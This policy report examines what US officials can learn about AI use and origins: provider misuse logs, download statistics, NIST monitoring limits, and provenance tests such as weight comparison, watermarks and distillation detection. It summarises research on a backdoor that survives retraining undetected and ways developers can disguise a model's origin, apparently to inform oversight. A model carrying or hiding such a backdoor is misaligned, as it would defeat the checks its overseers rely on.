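### What have closed providers disclosed?

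Investigators at closed providers use outside leads as well as their own logs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists automatic detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public information as sources of leads. The investigators then review the user's activity, try to identify the user, and ban the accounts. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the company began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a tip from WhatsApp and later passed information to other companies and the authorities.

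The resulting reports can be very detailed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking espionage group used Claude to run phishing attacks and to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and Anthropic published the names of its malicious programs. In another, operators in China, at least two of them undergraduates, used Claude around the clock to search for unknown flaws in a major security product. If these groups had used private copies of an open model, the records would have been on their own computers.

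Logs can also reveal trends. Anthropic's study *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these users, 69% had asked Claude for help developing attack tools, while 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network. The researchers scored each user's risk based on their threat profile, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

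Guru and colleagues acknowledge that some of that rise may be due to better detection. They also picked accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for everyone Anthropic banned for hacking. Anthropic (2025) reported a much larger total, banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and receiving 35,000 appeals. That total is of limited use to officials because it counts a ban for a minor violation the same as a ban for espionage.

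OpenAI has published fewer statistics of this kind and more case studies. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. The Chinese user was not the only careless one. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes other accounts that ran an influence operation and revealed some of their security precautions by having ChatGPT edit their internal work reports.

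Providers also study ordinary use. Anthropic's Clio tool summarises patterns across many conversations, and researchers have published a similar analysis of ChatGPT. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a CAISI report (NIST AI 800-4), discusses the limits of such studies. Clio's developers warned that patterns among Claude's users may not hold for other systems, and that Clio cannot determine with certainty what a user intended. Finer detail would tell officials more but would also make it easier to identify individual users.

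American officials can also demand a provider's records, using the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to request the content of conversations and national security letters to request limited information about a user's identity. They can have a company preserve data for 90 days while they seek the authority to see it. Anthropic says it received between 0 and 99 national security letters, orders and directives in 2024, aimed at between 0 and 99 accounts. Even 99 is far fewer than the number of bans, so national security agencies see very little of a provider's records this way. But they know which company to ask, whereas they would have to find the machine running a private copy before they could get its records.

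### What do the logs miss?

Published cases are weak evidence of how common misuse is. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. It also says it found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Outsiders cannot check that claim without Anthropic's records, and the company has a commercial interest in what it reports.

A single company also sees only part of an operation if the operators use different models at different stages, which OpenAI points out they may do. OpenAI's investigators could read the Chinese user's plans but could not see what the teams in the province had asked DeepSeek-R1 to do.

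Stolen credentials can make logs misleading as well as incomplete. Programs identify themselves to a paid model with an API key, a kind of password, so a thief's requests appear in the logs as the key owner's. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The hacker's software switched between keys, which mixed the attacks with the owners' normal traffic. Anthropic also describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, so Anthropic's logs would not contain those conversations.

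Logs are also better evidence of what people tried to do than of what they achieved. OpenAI investigated another scam operation, which ran fake dating services aimed at Indonesian men. The scammers' messages suggested they were making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this because its main evidence was what the scammers had typed.

### What can outsiders count?

The most common measure of an open model's use is how often people download it. In September 2025, CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. CAISI also found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, so officials could not have predicted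 its low download count from its test scores.

Download counts are a poor measure of use. A company can serve a million customers from a single download, and someone else may download the same model and never run it. Automated software also inflates the counts. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloads an old model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test their code, although hardly anyone uses that model.

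Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to correct for distortions in download counts in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day and leaving out models with fewer than 200 downloads. For many of their results, they counted only downloads of models less than a year old, because automated software accounts for much of the traffic to older ones. They still describe downloads as a proxy that is better for broad trends than for precise figures.

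Among models less than a year old, those from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, and those from American developers for 15.8%. These percentages show where the developers were based, not where the users were. Most downloads are of small models that officials have little reason to worry about. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, about 1/7,000 as many as Kimi K3.

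Repackaging makes it hard to count downloads even for a single model. Volunteers and companies compress popular models to run on ordinary computers, then publish the smaller versions under their own names. Three such groups received more than 22% of recent downloads. Longpre and colleagues sometimes credited these downloads to the original developer, but that requires knowing which model each version came from.

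Officials also depend on a private company, Hugging Face, for download data. It publishes only the past 30 days of downloads for each model. Longpre's team, which included several Hugging Face employees, used the company's internal records to go back further. The team has released its data, but they end before the release of any model CAISI tested in 2026. The team's public dashboard continues past that point with less precise figures.

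A company that offers an open model such as GLM-5.2 as a paid cloud service can log requests and ban customers, just as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. However, a banned customer can move to another host or download the weights. This is why UK AISI says that monitoring and bans "cannot be universally applied" to open models.

Routing services, which connect customers to many models through one account, also publish usage statistics. Longpre and colleagues considered using those from OpenRouter, the best-known service, but found that it had a limited selection of models and users, and that its statistics were skewed towards models people couldn't get through another paid connection. They also cite an estimate by Nagle and Yue that closed models account for 80% of use and 95% of revenue. If that is roughly right, most AI use already passes through companies that could log it. But any such estimate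 probably leaves out much of the use of private copies, because nobody collects records of it.

Surveys can cover some private use of open-weight models, since researchers can ask businesses and individuals what they run on their own machines. They work better for ordinary use than for misuse, because criminals have little reason to answer honestly. Even employers may not know which models their employees use. A participant at one of CAISI's workshops complained of "not knowing who's using what systems where", including on employees' personal devices.

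### What does NIST say about monitoring after release?

NIST AI 800-4 is mainly a survey of expert opinion. CAISI held three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sorted the results into six kinds of monitoring. They did not assess each kind for open models, but the last column below shows what outsiders could probably learn about a privately run copy.

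| Kind of monitoring | Question | What outsiders could learn about a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | How the published version performs, but not the user's modified one |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Nothing without the operator's records |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Only what users choose to tell them |
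| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | The published version's weaknesses, and misuse that has visible effects |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Little, unless an authority can inspect the operator |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Broad social changes, which are hard to connect with one model |

Workshop participants called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". According to the papers in the review, monitoring is difficult because nobody is in charge of all the copies, and because tracking what people build from them takes money and staff for as long as the copies remain in use.

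Most of the problems the report describes affect closed models too. There are few agreed standards for what to monitor, and experts are hard to hire. Companies have little incentive to publish unfavourable information, and privacy law can prevent them from sharing their logs. Participants also said many organisations did not check whether people were breaking their terms of service. So a government that moved users from open models to closed ones could not assume that anyone would carefully examine the logs this produced.

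Incident reports could fill part of the gap, because a victim can report harm without having access to the attacker's computer. Rao and colleagues name three public collections: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each uses its own criteria, and there is no central body that everyone reports to. One workshop participant said that incidents were "so dependent on news coverage", so small or embarrassing cases probably go unrecorded. When harm is spread thinly across thousands of people, it may not look like an incident to any of them.

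The victim of a phishing email rarely knows whether a model wrote it, let alone which one, and the developer of an open model may not know either. California's incident-reporting requirement also covers developers of open models, but they can report only the incidents they hear about. NIST published key practices on incident readiness in late 2026, but judging by their title, they cover only training and evaluation.

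### Would restriction bring users back to services that keep logs?

Some evidence suggests that people who could use open models still prefer closed ones. The Chinese user went back to ChatGPT after it had refused to help, even though colleagues reportedly had their own models. Criminals also work hard to get access to Claude. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of accessing an unreleased version. Anthropic says the group failed, but it could have used free open models instead. If new open models stopped appearing and the old ones went out of date, more people might choose closed models.

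This evidence is biased because closed providers' logs include only people who used a closed service at least once. The logs cannot show how many people never did. Operators who planned their campaigns entirely on private machines would not appear in OpenAI's reports unless some other clue exposed them.

The Takaichi campaign is the best evidence for displacement, the shift of use to places where a rule does not apply. When ChatGPT refused to help, the operators carried on without it. Some of the memes OpenAI found were labeled as AI-generated and did not appear to come from its models, but OpenAI did not establish which model had made them or whether any model had helped with the planning. The case also shows only how one group reacted to one refusal, whereas a limit on publishing weights would affect everyone, including people with less money and determination than a state security service.

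Price gives ordinary users a reason to choose foreign services. UK AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models could solve reliably, using developers' advertised prices. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was much wider between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.28. A customer who switched to DeepSeek's own service would still leave logs, but they would belong to a Chinese company that American officials could not easily compel to share them.

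The effect would also depend on what the government restricted. A ban on publishing new American models would not remove existing copies of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, so private use could continue for years. A ban on hosting Chinese models in American data centres could reduce the government's visibility, because hosting there is the only use of those models that leaves request logs in the United States. Some customers would move to American closed models, but others would move to Chinese services or private copies.

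Suppose a restriction moves 300 of 1,000 people who misuse private copies to closed American services. If those services detect a fifth of the misuse and report half of what they detect, officials learn of 30 people they would otherwise have missed. Suppose it also drives 200 people who misuse open models on American cloud services to private copies. If the cloud services had detected and reported misuse at the same rates, officials miss 20 people they would otherwise have learned of, and the net gain is only 10. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real restriction, and slightly different numbers would turn the gain into a loss.

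## Can officials trace which models a system was built from?

Officials can usually tell whether one model descends from another if they have the weights of both, and they can often tell from the models' answers alone. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, is much harder to prove. Officials need to test where models came from because most model pages on Hugging Face don't name a base model.

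A model's origins matter to regulators because developers build new models from old ones, and the new models can inherit the old ones' faults. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database lists as dangerous. They found 3,757 of these models in the code of public software projects. Developers had also fine-tuned the listed models into 419 others, and more than 1,200 applications hosted on Hugging Face referred to them. One small listed model, which judges the mood of a text, had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects. The researchers also looked for recurring patterns in code from 817 projects and found no step that checked where a model came from.

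A listing means a scanner found a danger, not that anyone has exploited it. Many of the dangers lie in file formats that can run a hidden program when someone opens the model, and safer formats exist. Behaviour a model has learned is harder to remove. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a hidden behaviour in a model and retrained the model for an unrelated task, and the behaviour still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the new task was within 0.2 percentage points of a clean model's, so an ordinary performance test would not have exposed the problem. If officials found something similar in a popular base model, they would need a list of the models built from it to know whom to warn.

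### What do developers declare?

A model's page on Hugging Face can name the base model it was built from. These records link models into family trees, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyses these trees for 1.86 million models. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members in five generations. An official worried about Granite could quickly get the names of its 146 recorded derivatives, but would miss any whose developers had not declared the connection.

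*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Developers trained some of these models from scratch and so had no parent to declare, but the figure doesn't show how many. Declared parents may also be wrong, since Hugging Face doesn't verify them. Laufer and colleagues took the declared parents as given, so their study can't show how often developers name the wrong one.

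Models tend to be less well documented the more steps they are from the original. Laufer and colleagues found model cards for 67% of all models. On average, a parent model's card was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivative models had cards whose wording suggested they were automatically generated. Poor documentation matters most for models several steps from the original. Longpre and colleagues found that 7% of downloads go to models that developers have modified in at least two rounds.

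Licences are an unreliable guide to origins too, because a model with a permissive licence may have been built from one with a restrictive licence. Among 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models, 15% of the derived models had a different licence from the parent, and most changes were from restrictive to permissive. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires developers to pass its terms on. When developers of derived models replaced it, they most often chose the Apache-2.0 or MIT licences, which contain no such bans.

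Finished software keeps even less information about the models it was built from. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 4,077 models with permissive licence labels and found that 95.8% lacked the licence text. Of the applications built on models that did include a licence and copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. Documentation gaps extend beyond obscure models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, used software to compile an inventory for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Every inventory had the basic identifying fields, but most had little or nothing about the model's limitations or safety risks.

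Even careful developers lose track of what went into their models. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) used an AI agent to search the public documents of four unusually well-documented releases and found 1,060 declared dependencies on other models and datasets, in chains of up to eight steps. The mathematics data behind the SmolLM3 model had passed through a filter trained with help from a Llama model. Some of the training data for DR Tulu, a research model, came indirectly from Claude. The developers had not known about several of the dependencies.

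Some uses of other models, such as filtering training data, leave little or no trace in the new model's weights, so officials will learn about them only if developers write them down. A disclosure law would help more here than published weights would. Officials should also be wary of short lists of outside models, because a developer that discloses less will seem to have used fewer.

### How do weight comparisons work?

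The units within a layer of a model have no natural order. Training starts from random numbers, so if two developers train their models separately, the 17th unit in one has no particular resemblance to the 17th unit in the other. Fine-tuning changes the weights but normally leaves the units in place. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this to test for a common origin:

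1. Take the same layer from both models.
2. Pair each unit in the first model with one in the second, choosing the pairs that give the greatest total similarity.
3. Check how often the partners have the same or nearly the same position.
4. Calculate how likely independent models would be to line up that well by chance.

With four units there are 24 possible pairings, so a perfect match would happen by chance once in 24 tries. Real layers have thousands of units, so a perfect match by chance is practically impossible.

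Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models that shared the Llama 2 design and correctly flagged all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was built by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the original amount. Officials can also choose the test's false positive rate. If they accept only results that chance would produce once in 1,000 tries, they should wrongly flag about one independent pair in 1,000.

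That guarantee assumes ordinary training. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the simple test by rearranging the model's weights without changing its answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that first works out which units in the two models correspond. It still worked after weights had been rearranged this way, and it also worked on models with different designs. But its false positive rate was estimated from 141 independent pairs, not proven mathematically.

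Bin Adil and Aamir have made weight comparison practical for routine use. Their tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical model instead of the full 15 gigabytes, takes about two minutes, and compares the result with 37 base models. In a trial with eight possible parent models, it identified the correct parent for all 13 models derived from one of them. It made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs.

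The tool made no errors in 107 comparisons, but that is a small sample for a tool that might support an accusation. The true error rate could still be nearly 3%. Even at 1%, checking a model against 37 unrelated base models would produce at least one false match about 31% of the time, if the errors were independent. Bin Adil and Aamir reduce this risk by reporting a match only when the estimated probability is at least 90%.

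Some developers merge several models by combining their weights. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) warns that merging makes family trees of models unreliable. Bin Adil and Aamir can partly reconstruct how a merged model was made when they already know the likely source models. For one merge with published proportions, they recovered those proportions to within 0.011.

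### Which hidden base models have people identified?

Outsiders have exposed several undisclosed base models. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that in June 2024 people showed that Llama3-V, which its developers had presented as their own work, was largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Zhu and colleagues tested Miqu-70B, a model leaked from Mistral, and confirmed that it came from Meta's Llama 2-70B. They could run the test because they had the weights of both models.

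The origin of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE is still disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer in that model and in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The correlation was 0.927, while unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and the group's analysis disappeared from the internet. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could repeat the analysis. A government laboratory could do this if it kept copies of the weights and published its method.

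### What if officials can only question the product?

A company that sells a model as a service may not show anyone its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the model's outputs. The researchers give the suspect model and a possible parent the same random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the researchers repeat the count with control models that are not ancestors of the suspect. The test identifies the possible parent as a parent only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

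Suppose officials use 200 prompts and three controls. The suspect gives the same answer as the possible parent on 120 prompts, or 60%. A standard way to compare this with a control is

z = (μ − μ₀) / √(2m(1 − m) / T),

where μ is the parent's rate of agreement with the suspect, μ₀ is the control's rate, m is the average of the two and T is the number of prompts. For a control that agrees 40% of the time, z = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4. A larger z means that chance is a worse explanation, and the p-value says how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

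| Control | Matches out of 200 | z | p-value | p-value must not exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4.00 | 0.00003 | 0.017 |
| B | 96 | 2.41 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| C | 100 | 2.01 | 0.022 | 0.05 |

The limits in the last column differ to account for the risk that any of the three comparisons could pass by chance. The smallest p-value has to meet a limit of 0.05 / 3, the next 0.05 / 2, and the largest 0.05. All three pass here, so officials would conclude that the suspect probably descends from the possible parent. If control C had matched on 108 prompts instead of 100, its p-value would have been 0.11 and the test would have been inconclusive.

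Nikolić and colleagues tested their method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95% of the family connections it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90% of those that existed. The method does badly with poor controls. Two medical models, for example, may agree often because of their subject, so comparing them with a general-purpose control would make them look related. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of reported connections that were real fell to 55% in one of the two collections of models tested and below 10% in the other.

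The largest models in these trials had 4 billion weights, about 1/700 as many as Kimi K3, so the test may not be as accurate on leading models. Heavy retraining also makes a model's answers less like its parent's, and a developer who knows about the test can try to disguise the answers. Comparing weights probably stays useful for longer than comparing answers, as the result for the retrained Llama 2 suggests.

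*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes prompts designed to reveal a base model's consistent preferences between pairs of words, and tests them on five base models and about 700 models suspected of being derived from others. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes naming a small group of possible ancestors, with a stated probability that the group includes all the real ones. That would suit officials who need to know where to investigate but are not ready to accuse anyone.

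### Can developers mark their outputs?

A developer can prepare for distillation by putting a watermark in its model's outputs. At most points in a text, several different words could come next. The developer uses a secret key to make some of them slightly more likely, creating a pattern that a reader would not notice but a statistical test can detect. A model trained on enough of this text may reproduce the pattern.

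*Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a detection method and tests it on 1,200 small models distilled from a watermarked one. Under a strict standard, which about one innocent model in 1,000 would fail by chance, the method caught 45% of them, compared with 1.3% for an earlier method. Under a looser standard, which one innocent model in 20 would fail, it caught 96 to 100% in a comparison of four source models. An agency that screened 1,000 innocent models under the looser standard would wrongly flag about 50, so it should use that standard only to choose which models to investigate further, not to accuse their developers.

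Stronger watermarks are easier to detect but can make a model's answers worse. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce this loss of quality by choosing the words that a distilled model is most likely to absorb. Further training can still weaken a watermark. Officials also need the developer's help to look for a watermark, and they can't add one to text that a competitor has already collected.

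### Why is distillation so hard to prove?

A distilled model can start from its own random weights and learn only from another model's text. Its weights then inherit no order from the other model's, so Zhu and colleagues' test correctly classifies the two models as independent. Investigators have to look instead for signs that the distilled model learned from the other model's text.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, identify a suspected student's likely teacher by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure each version's average surprisal on them, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Suppose surprisal on teacher A's answers falls from 2.0 in the earlier version to 1.6 in the later one, while surprisal on teacher B's falls from 2.1 to 2.0.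 A's score is 0.4 and B's is 0.1, so A is the more likely teacher. The method uses the earlier version as a baseline because some text is easy for any model to predict.

When Rawat and colleagues knew that one of the candidates was the teacher, they picked the right one almost every time, including for seven publicly released models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with ten candidates to choose from. But they had R1's full written reasoning, and when they used only its final answers, they never identified it. Many closed models show users only final answers or summaries of their reasoning.

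Deciding whether any distillation took place is harder than picking the teacher from a list of suspected models. The researchers removed the true teacher from the list and checked whether the method wrongly identified another model. It made no such errors on 19 students when they had set its threshold using other students of the same teachers. When they set the threshold without the true teacher's students, it identified the wrong model in 5 of the 19 cases. In a real investigation, officials might not know whether they had set the threshold using the right kind of teacher.

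The method's results for well-known models are correspondingly uncertain. They suggest that DeepSeek-R1 may have learned from OpenAI's o1, and that Alibaba's QwQ-32B may have learned from DeepSeek-R1. But gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, looked closest to DeepSeek-R1 and an early QwQ. Rawat and colleagues put little weight on this result because they had no suitable earlier version of gpt-oss and used GPT-2 XL, a much older model, instead. It is still a reason not to treat resemblance as proof of copying. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research.

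### What evidence supports the 2026 allegations?

American companies and officials made several accusations of distillation against Chinese developers in 2026:

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | More than 24,000 fraudulent accounts sent Claude over 16 million prompts |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | The largest known distillation campaign against Claude |
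| July | Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | Moonshot | Kimi K3 learned from Claude Fable 5 |
| 8 September | NSA and other US agencies | Six Chinese companies | They extracted abilities from American models |
| September | OpenAI | Moonshot | Large-scale distillation |

Anthropic's February figures come from its own account records. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a report for China's state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. Tian said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic's allegations were meant to hold China back. The first point is fair, but it does not rebut the claim that the companies used fraudulent accounts.

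Account records can show who sent requests and how many, if the company has identified the account holders correctly. They can't show how much of the text from the responses was used to train another model or how much difference it made. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the September disclosures also don't measure how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole.

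Kratsios's accusation was more specific because it concerned one model's influence on another. Chow (2026) reported it in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Researchers soon objected that there was no evidence for it. Some credited Kimi K3's technical innovations instead, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused the company of distilling models, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

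The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* indirectly supports Kratsios. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on hacking. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would have had few good answers to them in its training data. The argument is plausible but weak, because a developer who put less effort into hacking would get the same result. GLM-5.2 had similar strengths and weaknesses. A month after Kimi K3 appeared, GLM-5.3 did far better at writing attacks, so a Chinese developer found a way to acquire that ability.

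Officials could test the accusation more directly because Kimi K3's weights are public. They could measure the probability that the model assigns to Claude's answers and compare it with the probability assigned by an earlier version, Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot published in January. If Anthropic shared the conversations from the suspicious accounts, officials could also check whether Kimi K3 assigns higher probability to those answers than to similar ones that the accounts never received.

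The result might still be unclear. Rawat and colleagues detected distillation in only one of the seven students of one teacher model that did not write out its reasoning. A positive result would not prove misconduct either, since Moonshot might have used text from Claude that other people had posted online. Officials would need both the test and the account records to make a strong case.

### Which tests need published weights?

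| Test | What officials need from the suspect | What they need from the possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison | All or part of the weights | Weights, or a stored sample of them |
| Answer comparison | Answers | Answers, plus answers from unrelated models |
| Watermark | Answers | A watermark already in its outputs, and the developer's help |
| Distillation test using an earlier version | Token probabilities from the suspect and its earlier version | Answers, preferably with full reasoning |
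| Distillation test using the teacher's scores | Answers | Token probabilities |

The last test, from *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), reverses Rawat and colleagues' method by measuring how likely the teacher is to produce the suspect's answers. A cooperative developer of a closed model could run it against a foreign service whose weights no outsider has seen. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a method for investigators who have the student's weights but not the teacher's.

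A ban on publishing new American models would make tracing only a little harder for officials. They would keep the weights of older base models and could continue to identify models built from them. They would also have fewer new derivatives to trace, since outsiders can't freely retrain a model they can't download. Officials would still want reference weights for a closed model in case someone stole or leaked it, as happened with Miqu-70B. The developer could give them a small sample of the weights, such as Bin Adil and Aamir's, which takes up about 1.5 megabytes per model.

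A ban on using Chinese models would make tracing more important, because American companies that had built products on those models would have a reason to hide it. Officials could catch many of these companies by comparing their models' weights with those of the Chinese originals, if the ban still let officials download the originals.

Officials would lose the most ability to trace models if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights. Rawat and colleagues' test needs detailed access to the suspected student but only ordinary answers from the teacher, so it works best when an open model has learned from a closed one, as is alleged in Moonshot's case. If the next Kimi model were available only as a service, American officials would depend on watermarks, account records and whatever the service let them measure.

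## What would the US government know about models developed abroad?

For most foreign models, the US government can check only what their developers publish. American law gives officials little power over a company in Beijing, so published weights are often the best evidence they have. Officials could lose some of this evidence if the US government limited Americans' use of Chinese models, and much more if the Chinese government stopped its companies from publishing. Limits on American developers would leave foreign weights online, but might push more AI development abroad.

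### Who publishes the leading open models?

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 as examples. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of NTIA's 2024 report, raised the earlier worry that rival countries could learn from American open models, and noted that leading laboratories had already copied the design and training process of Meta's Llama 2.

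No single figure measures each country's share of use. Longpre and colleagues counted downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025 and found Chinese developers only slightly ahead of American ones. About two-thirds of the downloads were of models from everyone else, including European companies and the volunteers who repackage other people's models.

Figures from 2026 suggest a much larger Chinese lead among people who adapt models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, reported in March that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the most of any family. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a finding by ATOM, a project that promotes American open models, that Qwen's share of new adaptations rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. But adaptations are a poor guide to use, because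 a hobbyist can publish dozens of versions of a small Qwen model and a bank that runs GLM-5.3 privately publishes none.

Europe has no comparable position, although Mistral publishes models there. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* describes a market of closed American models and open Chinese ones, and warns that Europeans who adopt the Chinese ones uncritically will replace one dependency with another.

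American companies also build products on Chinese models. In April 2026, PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reported that Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, had acknowledged building its latest product on a Moonshot model. Sequoia Capital's impression is that most American AI start-ups use Chinese weights somewhere, though it invests in such companies. When CAISI tests a Chinese model, it may therefore also learn about American companies' products.

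### Would limits on American developers push work abroad?

The United States has never had a rule against publishing model weights, so American developers have had no reason to move abroad to publish them, and none is known to have done so.

The closest thing to a test is the export controls that the Commerce Department put on Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026. Two weeks later, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quoted the technology policy specialist Saif Khan, who expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". Khan was predicting what customers of a closed service would do, and they lost part of their reason to switch when Anthropic's models later came back on sale.

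Critics of the American controls argued in Lawfare in July that other countries would rationally look for alternatives, noting that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a Chinese model. But the controls on Anthropic can't explain why K2-Think's developers chose Qwen. K2-Think came out in September 2025, nine months before those controls, when its developers could also have used an American base model.

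Better evidence comes from counting what national projects need. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models, and 40 of those disclose how their developers built them:

| Approach | Projects |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 17 |
| Built on an existing open-weight model | 19 |
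| Both | 4 |

Of the 40 projects, 23 needed someone else's weights. If American companies stopped publishing theirs, later projects of this kind would have to use an old American model or a foreign one. This is the best reason to expect some switching to foreign models, because it depends on what people could still download rather than on their views of American policy.

If users switched from American to Chinese open-weight models, US officials would lose less information than it may seem. A ministry in Singapore that runs Llama or Qwen privately sends nothing to Meta or Alibaba, and CAISI could test either base model. The main difference is that Congress can subpoena Meta's records about how it trained Llama, but would have great trouble getting Alibaba's records about Qwen.

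If a developer moved abroad to publish its model weights, US officials could still download them. But they would lose the legal power to demand the developer's records, and the developer might no longer be willing to show them models before release. If the developer instead stayed and closed its models, officials would keep that legal power but could not download the weights. So if restriction drives developers abroad, the government would lose access to private information more than it would lose models to inspect.

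Individual researchers might leave even if their employers stayed. Lawfare cites a count by the research group MacroPolo in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. But Lawfare was arguing against a ban on foreign nationals' access to leading models, which would have prevented many engineers from doing their jobs, whereas a limit on publishing weights would let them continue.

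### What has Washington done about Chinese models?

The Trump administration discussed several measures after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quoted people familiar with the talks who expected slower pressure rather than a ban. They mentioned government purchasing rules, threats to use the Entity List (the Commerce Department's trade block-list) and public campaigns against American companies that used Chinese models. Another source described a plan to publicise possible backdoors while encouraging American open models.

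Officials had considered some of these ideas before. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that in 2025 the administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The NSA and the White House cyber office also considered a notice discouraging people from using Chinese models. TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* reports that the Commerce Department nearly put DeepSeek on the Entity List, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions. China could have responded by further limiting exports of rare-earth minerals, which chipmakers need.

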